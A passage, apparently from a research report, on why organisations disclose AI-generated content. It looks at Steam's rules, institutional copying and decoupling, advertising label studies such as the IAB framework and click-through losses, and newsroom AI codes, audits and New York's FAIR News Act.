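Valve meets the other two conditions only partly. Its reviewers can look at a game's artwork, but they often can't prove how somebody made it. They also have many games to review, and Dent (2026), in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules amid a flood of AI games*, reported that Valve was trying to clear a backlog. Its new rules require a game to have run for at least five minutes before Valve will review it (Harper, 2026, *Valve Forces Steam Devs To Play Their Own Games To Fight AI Slop*). That screens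 out games that nobody has tried to play, but it doesn't help reviewers detect undisclosed AI use.

Valve has a strong interest in keeping out material that could lead to a lawsuit. It gains much less from catching a harmless game with undeclared AI art, because it takes a share of every sale. When a Korean audience asked in October 2026 whether Valve would restrict AI-made games, Tom Giardino of its Steam business team replied, "I don't want to be a gatekeeper", according to Output Lag's *Valve won't ban AI-made games* (2026). He meant that developers should choose their own tools, and Valve still requires them to disclose AI content. But the remark suggests that Valve sees little benefit in policing AI use for its own sake. Legal risk is what first made Valve cautious about AI, so Steam is about as good evidence for the liability explanation as for the gatekeeper one.

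A gatekeeper's power also depends on whether makers can sell elsewhere. Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games runs a rival store, calls Valve's disclosure requirement irresponsible and harmful to developers, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). The composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell disagree and think developers should tell players. If developers could reach the same customers through a store that didn't require disclosure, Valve would probably find its rule harder to maintain.

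### Professional codes and copied rules

People who emphasise professional codes expect journalists or researchers to disclose AI use because their profession considers it proper. They expect organisations to adopt disclosure rules because respected organisations already have them. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them more effective. Some of the pressure to conform comes from bodies that organisations depend on, such as governments and gatekeepers. But organisations also copy successful peers when unsure what to do, and hire people who trained in the same way and belong to the same associations.

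Generative AI created this kind of uncertainty. An editor who had to write a rule in 2023 had almost no evidence about which rules worked, and borrowing one from a prestigious journal saved time and reduced the risk of blame. This could explain why most computer science conferences with disclosure rules borrowed closely from a few professional societies. If so, rules should also spread fast, because copying a page of text takes almost no effort.

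Similar rules don't prove that anyone copied, however. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research, treats similarity as one possible outcome of ideas spreading between organisations. Organisations that face the same law or gatekeeper might also end up with similar rules. Copying should leave other evidence, such as shared wording and omissions, and the reasons for adoption should change over time. When Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied civil service reform in American cities, also in 1983, a city's own characteristics helped to predict early adoption but not late adoption, by which time people expected a well-run city to have made the reform.

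Copied rules may have little effect on practice. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper, and that this brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. When a formal structure conflicts with the organisation's work, the organisation can keep both by separating them, which is called decoupling. The paper also expected such organisations to reduce internal coordination and control, because close inspection would expose the gap between the rule and the work.

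A journal that runs a detector on every submission might discover that many authors ignore its AI disclosure policy. It would then have to reject their papers or admit that the policy isn't working. A journal that never checks avoids this choice and can still point to its policy. Even an editor who sincerely wants authors to disclose may not check, because they lack the time to pursue those who don't.

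If this theory is right, we would expect policies to spread quickly, disclosure rates to hardly move, and organisations to avoid measuring the gap. Academia has many rules and hardly any disclosures, which fits this prediction but fits the penalty view equally well, since authors may want to comply and still fear what reviewers will think. Studying a field where disclosure carries little penalty would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the penalty view is right, people there would follow the rule, but if decoupling is right, many would ignore it unless somebody checks.

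Defenders of codes reply that habits form after rules are written. A written rule gives newcomers a standard to learn and gives editors grounds to ask awkward questions. By bringing more AI use into the open, it may also make such use seem normal and so reduce the trust penalty. Defenders therefore see a low disclosure rate two or three years after a rule appears as an early stage rather than a failure.

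Short and Toffel's results partly support this reply, because some facilities did follow through on commitments that could have stayed symbolic. But they were more likely to do so under close surveillance, and few professional codes come with anything comparable. A rule also doesn't by itself remove the trust penalty for disclosure, since Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even when it was mandatory. If codes do shape habits, disclosure among works made with AI should increase each year after a rule takes effect, and organisations with older rules should have higher rates. If rates stay flat for several years, the reply becomes hard to defend.

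### Four questions for the industry record

The explanations overlap, and more than one may be right in the same industry. They differ most clearly on four questions that the record can help answer.

1. **Is disclosure costly for the people who make it?** The reward and penalty views already disagree about this. If the reward view is right, nobody needs lawsuits, gatekeepers or codes to explain why disclosure spreads. Evidence on what audiences buy, click or read should count for more here than evidence on what they say.

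2. **Do rules that nobody checks change conduct?** Decoupling implies that they mostly don't, while the defenders of codes expect slow improvement. The number of organisations with a rule can't settle this. The useful comparisons are between disclosure rates before and after a rule, and between similar organisations with and without checks.

3. **Do gatekeepers want to enforce their rules?** A company may be able to detect undisclosed AI use and still prefer not to look, if enforcement would cost it sales, submissions or viewers. If the gatekeeper explanation is right, enforcement should be strictest where undisclosed AI use exposes the gatekeeper itself to losses. Wherever a gatekeeper has the technical means to check but disclosure remains rare, incentives are the likelier obstacle.

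4. **Does law add to voluntary action or replace it?** In the pre-emption model, companies volunteer in order to prevent a law, so once one passes they lose that reason to do more than it requires. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that close supervision makes voluntary commitments more effective. What companies do beyond the legal minimum, and in countries without a disclosure law, should help to show which effect is stronger.

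## Advertising: what a label costs and who applies one

Advertisers count clicks, so they can measure any loss from an AI label more directly than an editor or a novelist can. They also have a detailed voluntary rule, but the group that wrote it can't enforce it. Advertising is therefore a good place to see whether companies disclose AI use when doing so may lose them customers and nobody checks.

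### From scattered policies to a common rule

Until 2026 most brands set their own policies. In April 2024 the soap and skincare brand Dove promised never to use AI-generated images in place of real women. The fashion brand Guess used an AI-generated model in an advertisement in the August 2025 issue of *Vogue*. Small print disclosed this, and the advertisement drew heavy criticism. People objected more to the model than to the label, but fewer of them would have known the model was AI-generated without the label.

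American states began with political advertising. By the 2024 election, about two dozen had some rule requiring labels on political ads that use AI, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Scott Brennen of New York University told Marketplace that in his team's study, the labels hurt candidates who used AI.

Commercial advertisers had less guidance. The trade body IAB complained that some campaigns labelled even minor AI use, while others labelled nothing unless a law required it. Caroline Giegerich, who led its working group on disclosure, called American regulation "a free-for-all" in AdExchanger's *IAB's New AI Regulations Give Advertisers A Starting Point*. Her group brought together brands, agencies, publishers and platforms, and the IAB published their framework in January 2026. A second version in August added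 new laws and research but left the recommendations unchanged, Marketing Dive reported. The World Federation of Advertisers similarly recommends labels only when AI materially shapes what consumers believe, according to *Future of Marketing Briefing*.

### Where the IAB draws the line

The framework's materiality threshold rests on three criteria, which PPC Land lists:

- **Deception potential:** could a reasonable consumer be misled about the nature, origin or authenticity of the content?
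- **Material impact:** does the AI affect how the advertisement presents the product, its performance or other people's approval of it, in ways that influence purchases?
- **Expectation alignment:** does the content fall outside what consumers would expect from ordinary advertising production?

The IAB applies these criteria to dozens of cases. A watch brand that clones a dead celebrity's voice for an endorsement needs a label, even if the estate has agreed. A political campaign also needs one if it shows a digital replica of its candidate comforting residents at a disaster site he never visited. But a drinks company can use a digital replica of a living celebrity as its spokesperson without a label if the celebrity has agreed. A car maker can also use AI to remove safety rigging from a stunt without a label. Advertising text hardly ever needs a label, so a clothing brand can have AI draft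 hundreds of product descriptions without one.

The second version draws fine distinctions. In one example, a car company has permission to clone a racing driver's voice, and the clone describes a race that he really won. According to PPC Land, the advertisement needs a label if the driver seems to have recorded it at the track that day, but not if the clone reads an ordinary endorsement.

The IAB says its disclosure threshold depends on the effect on consumers, not the tools used. For realistic pictures and video, though, the rule mostly depends on how they were made. An image generated from a prompt needs a label even if it shows the product accurately, while a real product photograph on an AI-generated background usually doesn't. This is probably a sensible compromise, because a production team can say whether an image came from a prompt much more easily than it can predict what a reasonable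 consumer will believe.

The IAB wants advertisers to attach C2PA metadata with two extra fields to make compliance easier to check. One field records whether the AI use crossed the threshold, and the other records whether the advertiser applied a label. Platforms could then flag or reject advertisements that crossed the threshold but have no label. But the advertiser fills in both fields, so this would catch only companies that admit they need a label and then leave it off. Metadata also disappears when someone screenshots or re-saves a file. According to PPC Land, platforms currently turn the metadata into visible labels mainly for content generated with their own tools.

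### What the 31.5% figure measures

The best-known estimate of what advertisers lose by using an AI label comes from Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose, of New York University and Emory University. They compared advertisements by human experts with versions that an image model modified and versions that a model created from scratch. After a laboratory experiment, they ran a campaign for beauty products on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and in apps.

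*AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, published by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising software, gives the fullest account of the numbers. The campaign's ten versions appeared 105,999 times and drew 4,026 clicks. People clicked on 3.73% of the human-made advertisements they saw and 4.44% of those created by AI. The AI-modified versions did no better than the human-made ones. In the laboratory, participants found the modified versions less realistic, while the advertisements AI created from scratch produced stronger emotional engagement.

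Labels such as "AI-generated" brought the estimated click-through rate down to 2.56%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports the fall relative to unlabelled human-made advertisements, and the arithmetic agrees:

(3.73 − 2.56) ÷ 3.73 = 31.4%,

which matches the published 31.5% apart from rounding. The figure therefore describes a company that replaces a human-made advertisement with a labelled AI one. A company that already has an AI-created advertisement and is deciding whether to label it faces a different comparison:

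(4.44 − 2.56) ÷ 4.44 = 42%.

If the 2.56% also covers labelled versions of the modified advertisements, which did no better than human ones even without a label, the label itself reduces performance by between 31% and 42%. The IAB may therefore be understating its case when it quotes 31.5% as the loss from telling consumers about AI.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the figure. The study's abstract, reproduced in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), describes a reduction of "up to 31.5%", but NYU Stern's own summary, *The AI Advertising Paradox*, omits the "up to". The campaign covered one product category on one network. Google's software also helps decide who sees each advertisement, so different versions may have reached different people. Chance is an unlikely explanation, however. If the ten versions had similar numbers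 of impressions, the gap of 1.17 percentage points is nearly five times its standard error.

If these numbers are taken at face value, advertisers have a strong reason not to disclose their use of AI. An AI-created advertisement would get 44,400 clicks per million impressions without a label and 25,600 with one. If a click is worth 50 cents, the label costs the advertiser $9,400. A human-made advertisement would get 37,300 clicks, more than the labeled AI one.

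Two other studies with field data also found that disclosure had a negative effect. Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice combined experiments with data from Meta in eight studies, which MediaCat's *AI disclosure* summarises. Disclosure lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points because people thought the advertisements were low-effort and the products low-quality. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. The 2.23-point fall can't be compared directly with the 31.5%, which is relative. If the starting rate had been 3.73%, as in the Google campaign, it would have removed 60% of clicks.

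*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment on virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products on social media. In the experiment, which involved more than 1.8 million consumers, disclosing that the influencer was AI reduced clicks and video plays, particularly when the character looked very realistic. An online follow-up suggested that people reacted badly because the disclosure contradicted what they had assumed. The negative effect reversed among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before. This resembles the finding that programmers who use AI don't penalise colleagues for using it.

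### The study that found no loss

MediaScience, an American advertising research company, reached a more reassuring conclusion. It showed video advertisements to 900 Americans with one of four AI labels or none. Marketing Dive published these results:

| Label | Realised AI made the ad | Recalled the brand unprompted | Positive about the brand | Liked the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
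| Text in the first three seconds | 46% | 60% | 51% | 70% |
| Text in seconds four to six | 40% | 61% | 49% | 70% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 61% | 49% | 69% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 54% | 44% | 56% |

TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that none of the labels significantly affected any measure of performance. Duane Varan, who runs MediaScience, concluded that advertisers needn't fear the label if the advertisement is good.

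MediaScience sells AI video, so it has an interest in the conclusion that labels are harmless, although this alone doesn't make the result wrong. It launched an AI video platform, MediaPET.ai, which it promoted as matching expensive national advertisements at a fraction of the cost (MediaScience, 2025). The platform was a partner in the label study, as was the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, an Australian university centre for marketing research that had also done the analysis behind the launch claim. Neither report of the study names an outside funder.

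The size of the study is a bigger problem. If the five groups were equal, each had about 180 people, and a difference in liking would have to reach roughly ten percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The icon group scored seven points lower than the group without a label, both on liking the advertisement and on feeling positive about the brand. Those gaps could be noise, or they could be real losses that the study was too small to confirm.

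The labels also informed few people. Even when text stayed on screen throughout, only about half the viewers realised that AI had made the advertisement, and 36% realised it without any label. The text therefore informed only about 13 in every 100 viewers. If it made each of those people 30% less likely to enjoy the advertisement, overall liking would fall by about 2.5 points, far too little for this study to detect.

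This also raises a doubt about the Google campaign. If its labels had informed only 13% of viewers, clicks would have fallen by at most about 13%, even if none of those viewers had clicked, but they fell by 31%. Perhaps text on a still banner is easier to notice than text on a video. Or people who look closely enough to read a label may also be the most likely to click, so the labels reached a larger share of likely clickers. Repeating the experiment and asking viewers whether they had noticed the label would help settle this.

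### AI images that pass as human

In *AI in disguise* (2025), Exner, Hartmann and colleagues at Columbia, Harvard and the Technical University of Munich studied advertisements on Taboola, which places them on news sites. Their data covered 16.4 billion impressions from the summer of 2023, when Taboola released a free AI image generator. Their main comparison used 4,633 of these advertisements, with about 370 million impressions. They compared AI-generated and human-made images that the same advertiser launched on the same day in the same campaign, which removes most differences between companies and products.

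On average the AI images got neither more nor fewer clicks. The researchers then had five people rate how much each image looked like AI, on a scale converted to run from 0 (definitely human-made) to 1 (definitely AI-generated). In their statistical model, the effect of an AI image on the logarithm of the odds of a click was

0.287 − 0.518 × (how much it looks like AI).

AI images that every rater took for human work scored 0, and got about 33% more clicks than human-made images with the same score. This advantage disappeared at a score of about 0.55, slightly above the AI images' average of 0.49, and AI images with higher scores did worse than human-made ones. The raters were often wrong, and judged a quarter of the human-made images to be likely or definitely AI.

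Taboola didn't tell viewers which images were AI-generated, so the study measured the effect of suspicion rather than the effect of a label. Images that look AI-generated may also just be worse, although the researchers controlled for features such as colour and contrast. Still, if clicks depend on looking human-made, a label should reduce clicks most on the AI images that look least like AI. A label meant to keep people from being misled is also most needed on those images. Image models have improved greatly since 2023, so more AI-generated advertisements can probably now pass as human-made.

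Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean fewer sales. Among advertisements meant to produce purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in how often a click led to one. Nobody has yet shown how much revenue the lost clicks in the Google campaign would have cost.

### Why surveys, laboratories and clicks disagree

Advertisers may understand their audience poorly. In a survey by the IAB and the research firm Sonata Insights, 82% of advertising executives believed that Gen Z and Millennial consumers felt positive about AI-generated advertisements, but only 45% of those consumers did. The gap grew from 32 percentage points in 2024 to 37 in 2026, according to MarTech Series. However, Mobilocard's *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) discusses a survey in which almost half of ad buyers expected viewers to reject AI work.

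PPC Land, citing the IAB framework, reports that 73% of younger consumers said knowing an ad was made with AI would increase their likelihood of buying or have no effect on it. If the other 27% all stopped clicking, clicks would fall by 27%, which is close to the result of the Google campaign. The survey and the experiment seem to conflict mainly because the 73% figure describes the majority, while the 27% who answered differently could account for most of the lost clicks.

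Clicks are also rare, so a few people can change the rate a lot. In the Google campaign, human-made advertisements got about 37 clicks per thousand impressions and labelled AI ones got about 26. In one of MediaScience's groups of 180 people, the same difference would amount to about two people. A label can therefore reduce an advertisement's clicks by almost a third without changing most people's opinion of the brand.

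The setting also matters, because people in a laboratory watch the whole advertisement at the researchers' request, while people on a website decide in a moment whether to click. Surveys ask about AI advertising in general, and respondents may picture something different from the advertisement they later see. Clicks seem the best guide to how a label affects a company that advertises online, but a company that mainly wants people to remember its brand has more reason to look at results like MediaScience's.

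The wording of the disclosure may also explain some of the disagreement. In a small interview study that MediaCat describes, young adults trusted video ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than those described as fully AI-generated, which they called cheap and lazy. *More Than Saying "It's AI"* reports experiments in which greater transparency about what AI had done made the creative process more credible and improved attitudes to the ad. The benefit was larger when the company presented its disclosure as reactive instead of proactive, and when the ad carried a sign of regulatory compliance, a result that also counts against the reward view.

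### Nobody knows how many advertisements carry a label

No one seems to have published a count of how many AI-made advertisements carry a label, either before or after the IAB framework. There is more survey data on the use of AI. PPC Land reports that 83% of advertising executives said they had used AI in the creative process, up from 60% in 2024. In a separate survey, 72% of advertisers wanted industry standards for disclosure, but only 17% thought every use of AI needed disclosing.

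The labeling rate was probably very low at first. In 2023 Taboola did not disclose AI images to viewers, a practice that Exner and colleagues describe as following industry standards. Labels have since become more likely on some platforms. Meta puts an "AI info" label on certain advertisements when the advertiser declares AI use, according to the IAB, and Google gave advertisers a similar setting in July 2026. None of this shows how many advertisers declare their AI use truthfully.

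A researcher could use the IAB's two metadata fields to calculate what share of the advertisements marked as crossing the threshold carried a label. This would miss companies that ignore the framework or misjudge their own advertisements, so it would give an upper estimate. It would still be an improvement, because the IAB currently can't show whether its rule has changed anything.

There is no count of who labels voluntarily, but the experiments suggest who is likely to. Labeling hurts companies that sell efficiency or technology less than it hurts makers of handmade goods. It also does less damage to obviously artificial advertisements than to convincing ones. Unfortunately, consumers need the label least when an advertisement is obviously artificial.

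### Label fatigue or fear of regulation

MediaPost's *IAB's AI Disclosure Rules Seek To Calm Regulators, Consumers* suggested that cynics might see the framework as a way to head off regulators. The January version openly lists avoiding "regulatory mandates" among the benefits of early adoption, and presents South Korea's plan to label all AI-generated photographs and videos in advertisements as an example of what happens when an industry fails to regulate itself.

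The timing only partly supports the accusation. When the IAB published its framework, the European Union had already adopted the AI Act and New York had already signed its law on synthetic performers, so a voluntary rule could not prevent either law, though it might still influence other states and Congress. The IAB also updated its framework sixteen days after the EU's disclosure duties began to apply, and kept its recommendations. Under the pre-emption model, companies should lose interest in a voluntary rule once a law takes effect. The IAB seems to want to influence how strict the next laws are and to have a common rule for places without a law.

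The IAB publicly argues that too many labels would teach consumers to ignore them, which it calls label fatigue. The second version adds that labelling harmless uses "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers", as quoted in MediaPost's *IAB AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs By A Third*. Consumers partly share this view, and their ranking of which uses need a label is close to the IAB's own. Marketing Dive reported that in MediaScience's study, 60% thought an advertisement needed a label when AI simulated a human, but only 35% did for backgrounds and 21% for colouring and lighting.

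There is little evidence for label fatigue. MediaScience showed that viewers miss labels, but it didn't test whether seeing more of them makes this worse. Fatigue would also reduce the number of clicks advertisers lose, because people aren't put off by labels they don't notice. Fatigue is therefore a concern for consumers, whereas advertisers want fewer labels because of the lost clicks. The IAB uses both fatigue and lost clicks to support the same narrow rule.

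It also warns that labels can make unlabelled content more believable. This is a weak argument against labelling everything. If every AI-made advertisement had a label, consumers would be right to assume that the others were human-made. Under the IAB's rule they would often be wrong, since many advertisements that use AI have no label. The argument is stronger if many companies would ignore a blanket rule, because their unlabelled advertisements would gain credibility from the labels of companies that complied.

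The framework's icon is easier to criticize than its threshold. According to PPC Land, the second version lets advertisers use a small sparkle symbol instead of text. Participants in MediaScience's research preferred icons to text, but the icon tested raised awareness of AI by only two percentage points. The sparkle might do better once people learn what it means, but until then a company can comply with the framework while telling its audience almost nothing about its use of AI.

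As written, though, the threshold isn't especially lenient. It requires a label on realistic advertisements that AI creates from scratch, which were the most successful kind in the Google campaign, and usually exempts modified photographs, which gained nothing from AI. A company that follows the rule may lose up to 40% of the clicks on its best AI advertisements, and the IAB can't penalize a competitor that omits the label.

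## Journalism: newsroom codes and what readers are told

Large news organisations wrote codes promising openness about AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. But when researchers checked 200 American newspaper articles that a detector had flagged for AI use, only seven included a disclosure. This is unexpected if concern for reputation leads people to disclose AI use, because newspapers depend heavily on readers' trust and so have more to lose from distrust than most advertisers do.

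### How the codes spread and where they differ

Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and The Guardian had released AI guidelines by the summer of 2023, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). The Associated Press published its own that August and told staff to treat any generative AI output as unvetted source material.

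*Policies in Parallel?* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2025) compared 52 newsroom codes from twelve countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. Publishers had already begun to converge on transparency and human supervision, which Becker and colleagues attribute to the pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Lohn and Simon's *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (2025) gives an example of one of these pressures at the Financial Times (FT), where a manager recalled looking at "a ton of external examples" and said the FT was in line with most other publishers. Lohn ran AI products at the FT while she did the research, which gave her unusual access but may have made the account more favourable to the FT.

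CNTI (2026), a research centre for news and technology, concluded that newsroom guidance on AI was "not yet ubiquitous" and that existing policies tend to state principles without much practical advice.

Newsrooms also differ on when journalists must tell readers about AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) quotes one policy that requires journalists to disclose any AI-assisted content that editors approve for publication. At the Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, editors can fire anyone who uses generative AI to produce content, so in theory there is nothing to disclose. In 2025, Business Insider let its journalists draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers, according to UVA Darden.

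The FT bases disclosure mainly on how much the AI does without supervision. Under its guidelines, a notice should be more prominent when the process is more automatic, when it has more impact or when AI generated more of the result. Its chatbot, which uses the archive to answer questions with no journalist involved, carries a stronger notice than its AI summaries of articles. The FT doesn't disclose the AI tools that help its staff with search rankings, because readers don't see the output directly.

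Lohn and Simon found nine factors behind these decisions, and several have little to do with readers' trust. Some AI suppliers require a notice in their contracts. To use Google Translate, the FT had to display a particular logo and a paragraph in capital letters. Space on the page matters too, as does the effort of documenting how an investigation used AI. One manager also described a tension between the duty to disclose and the risk of undermining trust in the brand.

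Even a well-resourced newsroom has trouble getting staff to read its rules. An FT manager doubted that more than a couple of hundred of the company's 3,500 employees had read its framework for responsible AI use.

### The Maryland audit

Russell and colleagues, a team led from the University of Maryland, estimated how much AI text newspapers publish. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran them through the detector Pangram. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning some passages looked human and others looked like AI.

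The average hides large differences:

| Articles | Share flagged as partly or fully AI |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | over 15% |
| Owned by Hearst or Nash Holdings | under 1% |
| News in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal | 0.7% |
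| Opinion in the same three papers | 4.6% |

The gap between large and small newspapers is narrower than it looks. Russell and colleagues had circulation figures for only about half of the newspapers, mostly from around 2019. When they gave every newspaper equal weight, the averages were 8.5% at smaller papers and 5.0% at very large ones. The 1.7% figure is therefore probably low in large part because a few large papers publish many articles and hardly use AI.

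AI use also varied by subject. It was highest in weather reports, which newspapers have long produced from templates, and low in coverage of war and crime. One publication, the Argonaut, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. The researchers also found AI-written replies in the advice column *Dear Annie*.

Opinion pieces in the three national papers were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged for AI use as their news articles. Guest authors seem to be the main reason. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while fewer than 0.5% of pieces by veteran columnists were flagged. A newspaper can't disclose AI use that it doesn't know about, and Russell and colleagues suggest that editors ask contributors to declare it when they submit. Pangram classed about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces as mixed, so many of these writers may have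 written a draft and had a model polish it.

Readers have a practical reason to want to know whether an article was AI-generated. Russell and colleagues checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human. They found at least one invented or unsupported claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones.

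### Whether the detector can be trusted

Pangram's maker has an interest in these results because it sells AI detection and benefits when people believe that undisclosed AI text is common. Four of the audit's seven original authors worked for the company, including its co-founder Max Spero, according to a press release that FE News published.

The 9% figure nevertheless looks sound. Pangram measured a false positive rate of 0.001% on news in its own tests, and Jabarian and Imas, who work independently of the company, measured 0.08% in theirs. Russell and colleagues also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.10%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 190 of the audit's articles, out of the roughly 17,000 it flagged in total.

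On a test set of 1,000 articles, GPTZero, a competing detector, gave the same verdict for 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human and 78.4% of those it labeled AI. If those rates held across the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 8.6% of the articles, compared with Pangram's 9.1%. But the two detectors would often flag different articles, so the total is much more reliable than any single AI verdict.

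Errors matter more for the national papers' news pages, where Pangram flagged only 0.7% of articles and false positives could account for a seventh of those. Correcting for them would raise the ratio of the opinion flag rate to the news flag rate from 6.4 to about 7.3, so false positives don't explain the difference. The local news results are more doubtful, because the check on old text covered opinion pieces in three national papers, and the detector might flag templated local weather and sports reports more often.

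### Most of these newspapers had no public rule to break

Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged as apparently made with AI, each from a different newspaper, for any statement about AI. Seven (3.5%) had one. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. The first version of the audit, in October 2025, found a similar rate, with five disclosures in 100 articles, and the abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings still gives that earlier figure.

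They also searched each newspaper's website for an AI policy. Twelve of the 200 had a policy that allowed AI use, two had banned it, and 186 had no public policy. In the first version, seven of 100 had a public policy permitting AI.

At most 14 of the 193 articles without a disclosure appeared in a newspaper with a public AI policy, so decoupling can explain less of the nondisclosure here than in academic publishing. The other newspapers may have had private rules for staff, but readers would have had no way of knowing what those rules required.

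The totals don't show whether codes work where they exist. If all seven disclosures came from the 12 newspapers whose policies allowed AI, more than half of those newspapers disclosed, which would be a strong result for a voluntary code. If none of the disclosures came from those newspapers, the codes appear ineffective. Some of the mixed articles may also have needed no notice because they involved only light editing.

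Sampling one article per newspaper also gives a small weekly the same weight as a big chain's busiest website. Advance Publications, which owns cleveland.com and several other large sites, discloses AI use in its weather reports, 81% of which Pangram flagged. The disclosure rate among all flagged articles could therefore be somewhat higher than 3.5%.

### Readers ask for detail and then trust it less

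In a survey led by the nonprofit Trusting News, 94% of respondents wanted to know when journalists use AI, and 92% wanted proof that a human had checked the result. For *Transparency is more than a label*, Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people in focus groups what a disclosure should contain. They wanted it to be clear and detailed, with a phrase such as "generated by AI" next to the author's name and a logo in a contrasting colour to make it hard to miss.

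Readers ask to be told when AI is used, but they trust a story less when it is labelled. Luca Cian, who teaches at UVA Darden, and three colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 with more than 4,000 people. Labelling a story as AI-generated reduced trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. The label implied that a machine had done all the work, which is not how most newsrooms use AI.

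The experiment in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, published in January 2026, came closer to newsroom practice. The researchers recruited 40 people around a research institute, who each read twelve short articles on politics and lifestyle topics in three sessions of four. ChatGPT had either lightly edited the articles or written most of the text. The articles in the first session had no disclosure. In the other two sessions, one group saw a single line about AI use above each article, and the other saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

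| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line notice made no clear difference to trust or subscriptions. The detailed notice lowered trust, but only in lifestyle articles. Subscriptions were also lower with the detailed notice, but the drop was statistically clear only when AI had written most of the text. In that case 22% would subscribe, which is about four people in a group this small, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

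Length may not explain the difference. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the paragraph listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers of the paragraph could reasonably conclude that AI had done more. A fairer test would describe the same AI use in both versions.

In interviews after the sessions, eight of the 11 people who preferred a one-line disclosure wanted a way to get more detail, such as a link or an icon. This suggests that an outlet could keep the notice short and still offer detail to readers who want it. But six of the original 40 participants said they had missed or skipped a disclosure in at least one session, even though the researchers had told them to read it. The researchers excluded these six from the results. On a real news site, far more people would probably miss a one-line notice.

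Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate notice. Some of the FT's test users saw an AI tool on the page and assumed that AI had written the article.

### What changed after exposure

In an early scandal of this kind, the news site Futurism reported in January 2023 that the technology site CNET had been publishing AI-written personal finance articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers could find out about the AI only by hovering over the byline. CNET reviewed all 77 articles and corrected more than half. It also paused the project and moved the disclosure to where readers would see it. Exposure improved disclosure here, but it took an outside reporter and many errors.

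At Politico, the pressure came from its own journalists. During the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, Politico published AI-written live summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing, according to Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*. It also sold subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. Both the summaries and the reports contained factual errors.

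Politico's journalists had one of the media industry's first contracts with enforceable rules on AI (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*). In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that managers had broken it by failing to give the union 60 days' notice to bargain over new AI tools and by using the tools to do journalists' work without human oversight (CWA District 2-13, *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*). Politico later agreed to shut down the AI report tool and not to revive the AI summaries (NewsGuild, 2026).

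A contract has two advantages over a code. Managers can't change a contract on their own, whereas newsrooms can rewrite their guidelines "at will", as the union president Jon Schleuss told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. The people enforcing a contract also work inside the newsroom, so they can see which tools managers introduce, and they have a strong motive to look because AI threatens their jobs.

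But the clauses in the Politico case required managers to inform journalists, not readers, and they led to less AI use rather than more labels. Such a contract also does little about a reporter who quietly uses ChatGPT or a senator who submits an AI-written opinion piece. The Politico contract covers about 260 journalists there and at its sister publication, E&E News. Small local newspapers use the most AI, and many of them probably have no union to negotiate a similar contract.

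### New York's bill on AI-generated news

American journalists' unions have also sought a disclosure law. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act, 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly (Whittaker, 2026, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*). The final text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), requires a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". A court could fine an outlet $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The state's attorney general could subpoena records, which would solve much of the problem readers have with verification.

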